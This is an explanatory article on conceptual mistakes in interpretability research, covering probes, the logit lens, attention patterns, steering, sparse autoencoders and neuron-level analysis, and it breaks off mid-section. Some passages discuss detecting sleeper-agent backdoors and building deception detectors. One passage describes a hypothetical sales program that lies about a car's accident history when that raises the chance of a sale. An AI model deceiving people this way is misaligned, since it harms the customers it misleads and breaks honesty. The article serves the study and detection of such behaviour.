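# Conceptual mistakes in interpretability research, and whether checklists and automated checks can catch them

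## What interpretability claims say and how they can be mistaken in kind

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability works from a network's internals, which are its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its parameters (the numbers set during training). Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to find that out by experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives safety as a main motive for the work. A developer who could see how a model arrives at its answers might catch deception that isn't apparent from the answers.

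Interpretability results usually reach the public as short claims, such as "this part of the model represents X" or "this head does Y". Two such claims can look alike but rest on very different experiments, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of the architecture and the tools.

### How a transformer works

Most current work studies transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It starts with a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors have 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that many newcomers practise on.

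That vector is the beginning of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, each layer computes

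$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum: the original token vectors plus everything that the layers so far have added.

"Attn" stands for a set of attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones that add up to one. The grid of these weights is the head's attention pattern. The head then uses the weights to average vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head uses different weight matrices to determine where it takes information from and what information it takes, so the two are separate.

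"MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. People usually call the entries of the intermediate vector neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at each position into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

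### The tools, and the claim each can support

Some tools only record what a network does as it runs. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's activations. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the property can be decoded from those activations, but not that any later layer uses it. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the property, as when a part-of-speech probe relies on word frequency.

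The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer to list the tokens the model would favour if the computation stopped there. This assumes that the middle layers use the same format as the last one, which may be false. Barez and colleagues class the results as correlational, meaning that one can recover these tokens from the activation whether or not the model uses them.

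A plot of an *attention pattern* supports a claim about which positions a head drew on for a given input. It doesn't show what information the head moved or whether the output depended on it. *Top-activating examples* are the inputs on which a neuron or other unit is most active, and researchers look for a common theme in them. These examples support a description of the unit only when it is highly active. Even then, many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, and a short list of examples can easily miss all but one of them.

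Other tools intervene on the network. *Ablation* removes or overwrites a component's output, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. If performance on a task falls, the component mattered to that task under that kind of removal. The component may still have contributed even if performance holds, since networks often have redundant pathways.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run with the one from another run and measures the change in output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher can overwrite the activation at layer 5 with its value on "The Colosseum is in" and see whether the output moves towards "Rome". In symbols, for a set of components $S$ and an input $x$,

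$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation and $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the logit of the right answer. A large value supports the claim that this replacement, at this place, changes the output on the inputs tested. It does not rule out that replacements elsewhere would do the same.

*Steering* adds a vector, at a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model generates text. The vector is often the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on another. Researchers have built such a vector for refusal, and adding or removing it strongly changes how often models decline requests. A steering result supports the claim that the vector controls the behavior over the tested range, but the vector may disturb several things at once or work through a route that the model does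 not ordinarily use.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) belongs to neither group. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many items at once. Each item is an SAE latent, often called a feature, and researchers usually name it from its top-activating examples. Training establishes that this dictionary can rebuild the activations from a few items at a time. Other dictionaries may do so about as well, as Joshi and colleagues note, so even a well-named latent is only a candidate for a working part of the original network until someone intervenes on it.

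### A ladder of claims

These tools feed claims of very different strength. Four rungs cover most of what researchers assert:

1. Presence: this information is present. ("Sentiment is decodable at layer 6.")
2. Effect: this component affects the output. ("Ablating this head lowers accuracy on subtraction.")
3. Mechanism: this component works in this way. ("This head finds the earlier copy of the current token and raises the score of whatever followed it.")
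4. Generality: this holds in general, on other inputs, tasks or models.

Joshi and colleagues use a related ladder, Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. The ladder here follows the wording of ordinary papers more closely.

The step people most often take for granted is from finding information in a model to concluding that the information affects its output. Joshi and colleagues recount the case of BERT, an older language model. A linear probe can identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. Yet when researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed, which suggests that its performance did not depend on that information.

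A presence claim can still be enough for some tasks. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden dangerous policy that a trigger in the prompt sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2024 that a simple linear detector could separate triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. An alarm relies on the signal being present, and it can work without an explanation of how the model produces the dangerous behaviour.

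The induction circuit is the usual example of a well-supported mechanism claim. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small transformer with two layers and only attention heads, Elhage and colleagues found a head that copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C therefore contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer uses this information to attend to C and raise its logit. The account specifies the parts and what passes between them, and it predicts, for example, that the later head should fail if the earlier one is removed. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, which have more layers and MLPs, so even for this claim, showing that it generalises takes separate work.

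An experiment in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how far demonstrating an effect can fall short of identifying a mechanism. Quirke looked for attention heads that might carry the instruction "add" or "subtract" in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of the best candidates came from Qwen, on questions about clock times. Ablating a set of five heads cut the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these questions and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Probes could read the type of task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt positions alone repaired 82% of the damage.

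Quirke then tested whether the head carries the operation by moving its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head held "add", the model should have leaned towards the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the activation came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. The patch had carried over something broad about the prompt, and the claim that the head holds "add" failed the test, though many readers would have accepted it on the earlier evidence. Quirke notes that the full set of controls covered roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and that a portable "add" state may exist in untested components.

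The rungs of this ladder do not always come in order, because a researcher can show that a component has an effect without knowing what information it holds. Generality is a second dimension, since one can generalise a presence claim as rashly as a mechanism claim. It is at the top because authors tend to claim it last, often by omitting from the abstract a qualifier given in the results, such as "in GPT-2 Small" or "on these prompts".

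### What counts as a category error

From here on, "category error" means treating one kind of thing as another. In interpretability, this takes two forms. One is using evidence for a claim on one rung of the ladder to support a claim on another. The other is mistaking one kind of object for another, such as a correlate for a working part, a label for a cause, or a chosen example for a typical case.

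Evidence on the wrong rung is often sound in itself. A second position paper, *Position* (2026), asks authors to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It describes a habit of "validation metric substitution", in which a good score on some measure of quality stands in for the assumptions that a causal claim needs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. In that scheme, the same mistake is publishing a description as though it had already been validated.

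An older example of confusing kinds of object comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor touring the buildings of a university and then asking where the university is. The visitor has already seen it, since the university is the way those buildings are organised. The LessWrong post *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* applies this to language models. People say that a model "believes" or "intends" something, then look for a single internal variable that corresponds to the belief or intention. Sometimes there is one, or something close to it, as with refusal, but in other cases the state may belong to the system as a whole. For example, a chess program with a tree search can "know" that one move is better than another even though no single variable stores that fact.

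A commenter on the post thought "category mistake" was too strong, because some algorithm must implement the recognition of a good move, even if nobody can describe it simply. The post's defenders replied that the mistake is expecting a single simple counterpart to that recognition, which seems right. Searching for a direction is a reasonable experiment, but researchers make a mistake if they assume beforehand that the direction must exist, or treat whatever they find as the recognition itself.

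Category errors are easy to confuse with bugs and statistical mistakes. A bug makes the code do something its author didn't intend, such as reading layer 7 instead of layer 6. A statistical mistake gives a poor estimate of the right quantity, for example because there are too few samples or test data leaked into training. A category error can remain even when the code and statistics are correct. For example, ten times as much data will give a more precise estimate of a probe's accuracy, but that accuracy will still be a measure of decodability. These kinds of mistake sometimes overlap, as when five hand-picked examples are both a bad sample and the wrong kind of evidence for a general claim.

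### An invented example: the "uncertainty direction"

In a fictitious case, a beginner writes 1,000 hedged sentences ("It might be that the bridge is closed") and 1,000 flat ones ("The bridge is closed"), runs them through GPT-2 Small and records the residual stream after layer 6 at the last token of each. A linear probe trained on half of the sentences classifies the other half with 95% accuracy. The beginner also presents five striking prompts, all about doubt, whose activations lie far along the probe's direction. When the beginner adds this direction to the residual stream during generation, the model begins to write "perhaps" and "I'm not sure". The beginner concludes that GPT-2 Small represents its own uncertainty along a single direction and uses it to decide when to hedge. In this example, the code is correct and the figures are accurate.

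The probe's accuracy shows only that the model's activations contain information that distinguishes the two sets of sentences. That information may not be the intended concept, because the sets differ in words like "might", and a probe could do well on traces of those words alone. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about a probe with 95% accuracy on sentiment. Many directions may score about as well, so the accuracy is not enough to identify "the" sentiment direction.

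The five prompts also support the claim that the direction is present, but they add little evidence for it. The beginner chose them because they were striking, so they are a poor guide to how the direction behaves on ordinary text. They would have to be a random sample to have any bearing on generality. Barez and colleagues list the use of carefully selected examples, with no report of failures or coverage, as one of the field's ongoing problems.

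Steering supports a claim about effect, namely that adding this vector at this strength changes what the model writes on the prompts tried. The beginner has not compared it with a random vector of the same length, so adding any vector of that length might cause some of the change. Steering also doesn't show whether GPT-2 Small relies on that direction when nobody adds the vector. Joshi and colleagues would call the vector a control handle, and they distinguish that from the claim that the model represents the concept.

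The conclusion asserts a mechanism ("uses it to decide") for the model as a whole, but the report has no evidence for either the mechanism or its generality. The beginner has not identified which heads or MLPs write to the direction or which later ones read from it.

In writing "its own uncertainty", the beginner also mistakes a property of the text for a state of the model. The labels describe sentences, while the model's uncertainty about the next token is measured by how widely its output probabilities spread. For example, after the words "I'm not entirely", a model may be nearly certain that the next token is "sure", even though the sentence expresses uncertainty. The name "uncertainty direction" makes this mistake hard to notice.

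More experiments could lift parts of the claim. The beginner could remove the direction $w$ from each activation $h$, by computing

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and check whether the model hedges less on fresh text. That would bear on whether the model ordinarily uses what lies along $w$, although an unchanged result could mean only that the information exists elsewhere too. Checking the direction against the spread of the output probabilities would test the name. Tracing what writes to $w$ and what reads from it would be a start on mechanism. Until then the defensible report is a short one: hedged and flat sentences are linearly separable at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, and adding the probe's direction makes hedging words more likely on the prompts tried.

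### Three kinds of check

A reader can see most of the invented report's mistakes without new data, so a routine check might catch them. A checklist is a set of questions that a person answers about a piece of research, such as whether the verb in each claim matches the experiment behind it. Joshi and colleagues provide one for practitioners. A linter is a program that checks code or text against fixed rules. It could flag a steering script that has no random-vector comparison, but it would not judge the research as a whole. A language-model reviewer is a language model asked to find faults in a piece of research. Some of these reviewers also run the code, as MechEvalAgent does in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026).

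## Mistakes that can be shown from the architecture alone

Some claims about a transformer conflict with the equations that define it, so a reader who knows those equations can find the mistake without running the model. Other mistakes come earlier, when researchers choose whether to describe a coordinate, a neuron, an SAE latent or a psychological state. The architecture is less conclusive about these choices, but it does show which ones need to be justified.

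### Attention weight is not information moved

It is tempting to read a bright square in an attention plot as a transfer of information from one token to another. The plot shows only part of what a head computes. At position $i$, the head's output is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the normalised residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The value matrix $W_V$ turns $x_j into a shorter "value vector", and the output matrix $W_O$ turns that back into a vector of the stream's size. An attention plot displays $A$ alone. The contribution of position $j$ is the whole product, so its size depends on the two matrices as well as on the weight.

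Take a toy stream with two dimensions and a head that puts weight 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on the word "France". Suppose the matrices turn the first token's vector into (0.02, −0.01) and the vector for "France" into (3, 4). The output is

$$0.9\,(0.02, -0.01) + 0.1\,(3, 4) = (0.318,\ 0.391).$$

The part from "France" has length 0.5 and the part from the first token has length 0.02, so "France" contributes about 25 times as much to the output with a ninth of the weight. "This head attends to the first token" would therefore be a poor description of the head, even though it describes the plot correctly.

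Real heads often behave like this. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing when no earlier position is relevant. It can instead learn to put most of the weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. The first token is convenient for this because every later position can attend to it.

There is another reason to discount the first token. Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the first position depends on the first token alone. Many models start every text with the same marker token, and then that vector is identical for every prompt. Even if the value vector is large, what the head copies from there contains no information about the prompt. (The weight can still vary from prompt to prompt, so the amount copied may be informative.)

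A related mistake is to assume that a position represents only its own word. By the middle layers, the residual stream at "France" also contains information that earlier heads have copied from other words. The induction circuit depends on this copying, because its later head attends to C partly on the basis of information stored there about the preceding B. Plotting the length of each product $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ takes only a few lines of code and corrects for small value vectors, but it does not show which information the vector contains or whether a later layer uses it.

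### What the additive residual stream does and does not justify

Researchers sometimes defend steering vectors and the logit lens by pointing out that the residual stream is linear. John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what it is supposed to be linear with respect to. After $\ell$ layers, each with an attention and an MLP sublayer, the stream at one position is the sum

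$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{2\ell} u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the vector that sublayer $k$ added. This is linear in the updates, with a weight of one on each. But the updates depend on one another. If a researcher adds a steering vector $v$ after layer $q$, the later stream becomes

$$h'^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + v + \sum_{k=2q+1}^{2\ell} (u'_k - u_k),$$

where $u'_k$ is the update that sublayer $k$ makes after the change. Someone who expects the old stream plus $v$, or plus some simple function of $v$, is assuming that the last sum is small or simple, and the architecture does not guarantee either. The MLPs apply nonlinear functions, each normalisation step rescales the vector, and the heads also draw on other positions. Hewitt puts most of the blame on the MLPs and the normalisation.

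Normalisation alone can reverse the expected effect of a steering vector. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the next layer first divides it by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). Adding the steering vector (2, 8) changes the stream to (5, 12), which has length 13, so the next layer gets (0.38, 0.92). The first coordinate rose from 3 to 5 in the stream but fell from 0.6 to 0.38 after normalisation. The output of a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 - 0.5)$ on the normalised stream would drop from 0.1 to zero, even though the steering vector's first coordinate is positive. Doubling the steering vector doesn't double the change either, since the stream becomes (7, 20), which normalises to about (0.33, 0.94).

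Hewitt also observes that the argument from additivity is too broad, because it would justify linear methods for every neural network. Even in a network without residual connections, each layer's activation is a weighted sum of all the outputs so far, with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest.

Some people make the narrower claim that each layer performs a "linear read" and a "linear write". Hewitt rejects the linear read because a function that starts with a matrix multiplication can still be highly nonlinear. The note argues too broadly against the linear write, because it assumes that the MLP's output is normalised, so that the update is not even a linear combination of the neurons' output vectors. That is true of some architectures, but GPT-2 and Llama normalise the input of each sublayer instead. In those models, the MLP's update is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each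 multiplied by that neuron's activation (plus a constant in GPT-2). The main argument still holds, because the activations depend nonlinearly on the residual stream.

Hewitt concedes that additive interventions work to some extent on interesting high-level concepts. One possible reason is that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information. That would be a fact about trained models, which researchers have to establish by experiment, for instance by showing that steering beats prompting. A paper can therefore report that a steering vector worked, but it can't cite the architecture as the reason to expect that it would. Hewitt also allows that a model's predictions are log-linear in its last layer, so a paper can split the final logits into contributions from each sublayer if it holds the last normalisation fixed.

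### Reading an early layer in the last layer's coordinates

As a formula, with $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, the logit lens is

$$\text{lens}_\ell = W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(\ell)}).$$

The multiplication is possible at any layer because all layers share one stream of the same size, but a given direction may not have the same meaning at every layer. *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 post by nostalgebraist that introduced the method, found that the predictions gradually converge on the final one and often get close well before the last layer, but that very early layers could produce nonsense.

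A plausible wrong answer from the lens is worse than nonsense, because readers are less likely to notice the mistake. For example, let the first coordinate of the final stream be the logit for "Paris" and the second the logit for "Rome", and ignore normalisation. Suppose that the early layers store "Paris" along the second coordinate, so that the stream at layer 3 is (0, 2). The lens gives "Rome" a probability of 88%. Later layers add (2, −2), so the final stream is (2, 0) and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 88%. A researcher might report that the model at first predicted "Rome" and that later layers corrected the error, although no layer represented Rome.

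Because the stream is a sum, the lens reading in this example, (0, 2), is exactly what the layers so far have contributed directly to the final logits, before later layers add to it or cancel it. The mistake is to treat this running total as the model's current guess.

The problem has practical consequences. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly available models. Its explanation is "representational drift", meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. The paper's remedy is to train a correction for each layer,

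$$\text{tuned}_\ell = W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell),$$

choosing the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. In the Paris example, the right $A_\ell$ is a quarter turn. The tuned lens therefore gives the best prediction that such a correction can extract from a layer, which is a presence claim of the kind that a probe supports. It doesn't show that the model had made that prediction by then.

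Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It measures how small changes to a middle layer affect later computation, and averages these effects over many token positions to get one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) that very noisy values at some positions corrupt the average, and offered an improved version. Another variant, described in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, produces fewer incoherent tokens at early layers. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the J-lens on that smaller model. These lenses all drop the assumption of shared coordinates, but each still applies a single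 linear map to a whole layer, so Hewitt's question about what justifies linearity applies to them too.

### Privileged bases

A basis is a choice of axes for describing vectors. It is privileged if something in the architecture treats those axes differently from any others. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Once the learned parts of the normalisation steps are absorbed into the neighbouring matrices, one can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation matrix $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of $R$, without changing the model's outputs. The coordinates of the stream then hold different numbers, so the architecture does not support a claim such as "coordinate 300 of the residual stream encodes gender". Training may still make some coordinates special, but a claim that it has done so needs evidence.

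Rotating an MLP layer's activations before the nonlinear function and rotating them back afterwards can change what the layer computes, because the function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). This gives researchers a reason to examine individual neurons, but it does not guarantee that each neuron stands for one thing.

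A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated features. Superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles, is one explanation of polysemanticity, but there are others. For example, if one feature raises the activations of two neurons and another raises the first and lowers the second, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition, along with nonlinear and compositional representations. A paper that reports superposition because it found neurons responding to unrelated inputs has presented an explanation as an observation.

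### Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own units?

Researchers turned to SAEs mainly because of superposition. Some hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) made that hope precise enough to test. The paper calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones).

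To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call "stitching". If an added latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, it contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates information already there, and it can instead replace its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they counted a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller SAE.

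By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smallest SAE's reconstruction error was 0.589 higher than on other inputs, while the second-smallest SAE's was 0.293 higher. The 657 novel latents showed a similar pattern on average. The smallest SAE had missed some information altogether, so its latents were not just coarser versions of those in the second-smallest.

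Atomicity fails because the training objective can favour latents that combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. One common penalty adds up the activations. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 with two latents, but 1.41 with a single latent of unit length pointing along (1, 1). The objective therefore favours the "blue square" latent even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

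Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, applied to a dictionary of 49,152 latents, rebuilt each latent from about four meta-latents on average and explained 55.47% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein split into several meta-latents, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

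The stitching result seems the stronger of the two, because the meta-SAE left almost half of the variance unexplained, and decomposing directions doesn't show that the network itself builds "Einstein" from those pieces. The study covers only two language models and no very large SAEs, and Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. But the results are enough to show that people can't infer "X is one of the model's basic units" from "the SAE has a latent for X", as they commonly do, since a different dictionary size could have split that latent or merged it with another. SAEs trained on randomly initialised networks can also score well on the usual aggregate measures. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

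### The return of single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the case against interpreting single neurons was mistaken. Cammarata had originally helped build that case. For several years, a careful reviewer would have objected to any paper that interpreted single neurons, and would have had good evidence. Cammarata cites two results from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

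In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of jobs come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other apparent mixtures come from the limits of the measuring tool. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool analysed only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next.

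Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds its activation times one fixed vector, as the companion piece, *Part 2*, explains. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

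Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This complicates the objection to the logit lens because it suggests that layers share more of their coordinates than representational drift would imply. The two findings can both be right, because a lens reads a layer's whole stream, including its earliest contents, and a neuron's output may still change meaning in some layers. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret the neurons' outputs, so their figures depend partly on how good that lens is.

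Other teams have measured how many neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE latents. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

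The share of neurons needed for each token depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A description of every neuron involved in one prediction would therefore get longer as models grow, even if each entry were clear. In the model that Goodfire tested, the share kept under Goodfire's own rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% when an always-on expert is included.

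Some researchers doubt that the change of view matters much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score, since the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". Using neurons removes the need to choose a dictionary size, because the model fixes how many there are, but the person labelling them still has to decide where one concept ends and another begins.

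The rule "never interpret single neurons" no longer holds in every case. It summarised what researchers had found in particular models with the tools of the time, so it could become false as models and tools changed. The rule about attention weights is safer because it follows from the formula for a head's output, and it will hold for as long as models compute attention that way. A reviewer who applies both rules with equal confidence will now reject some sound work on neurons.

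### "Deception" as a description from outside

The problem of units also arises with words like "deception", which come from ordinary psychology. People use the word to describe what an agent does in light of what it seems to believe and want. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* warns that there may therefore be no single variable that corresponds to deception, as with the chess program's knowledge of a good move.

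A hypothetical program sells used cars, using a record of each car's history and picking the answer that gives the best chance of a sale. A customer asks whether a car has been in an accident, and it has. The program estimates a 30% chance of a sale if it answers yes and 60% if it answers no, so it answers no. The next customer has already seen the accident report, so the program estimates 50% for yes and 10% for no, and it answers yes. An observer would reasonably call the first answer deceptive, but the program ran the same code both times and has no variable that represents deception. The deception is a relation between the record, the answer and the program's estimate of how the customer will react.

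A monitor could still detect the deception by comparing the program's record with its answer and flagging any mismatch. It would have to read both and know how they relate, which is different from finding a single "deception direction". A language model might have such a direction, but the refusal direction is weak evidence that it does.

One commenter liked much of the thinking but found the post overconfident. Its title implies that work on detectors should wait for a conceptual solution, and the commenter wanted more detail about what would go wrong if it didn't. The commenter also thought the post was poorly calibrated in predicting that a reliable detector would still not be possible even with many more interpretability results. Another commenter hoped that a single direction might exist and give researchers some time, even if it stopped working on more sophisticated systems.

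A defender of the post had two fallback positions. Even if many mental states had single internal counterparts, the ones that matter for safety might not. And if those did too, researchers might not find the counterparts before models could carry out a deceptive plan. The second position is a forecast about the pace of research, and it could hold even if the conceptual argument were wrong.

To measure how reliable a deception detector is, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack such examples. The used-car program shows part of the difficulty. The reader can tell that its false answer is deceptive only by knowing what is in its record and how it chooses, and a transcript of the conversation would include neither.

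## Experiments where the right answer is "nothing there"

Some doubtful findings are consistent with how the architecture works. An accurate probe or a tidy label for an SAE latent doesn't show whether the finding reflects anything the network learned in training. A null control can help, in which researchers run the same method on a case where the claimed finding should be absent, such as a network with random weights, and compare the results.

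If the method finds much the same thing in both cases, the finding is weak evidence of learning. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{finding})}{P(\text{not learned}\mid\text{finding})} = \frac{P(\text{finding}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{finding}\mid\text{not learned})}\times\frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}.$$

Suppose a method produces a convincing explanation for 90% of the networks that learned some mechanism and for 85% of those that didn't. Someone who initially gave a network a 50% chance of having learned the mechanism should raise that to only about 51% after seeing such an explanation. If the false positive rate were 5% instead of 85%, they should raise it to about 95%. A paper that reports results only for a trained network leaves the false positive rate unknown.

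### Saliency maps after randomisation

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests on several popular methods for making these maps. In one, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise arbitrary pairings.

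Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much the classifier's score changes with each pixel, changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps after the top layers were randomized. Its maps look convincing because they outline the objects in a picture, but an edge detector, which needs no training, outlines them too.

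A map that passes these tests depends on what the network learned, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels. A map can fail for more than one reason. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the original picture stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is. How similar two maps appear also depends on whether the comparison includes the sign of each pixel's score or only its size.

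### Control tasks for probes

With probes there is a further suspect, because the probe itself learns. John Hewitt, whose note on linearity came up earlier, and Percy Liang addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They left the network alone and randomised the labels instead. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for example. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined

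$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

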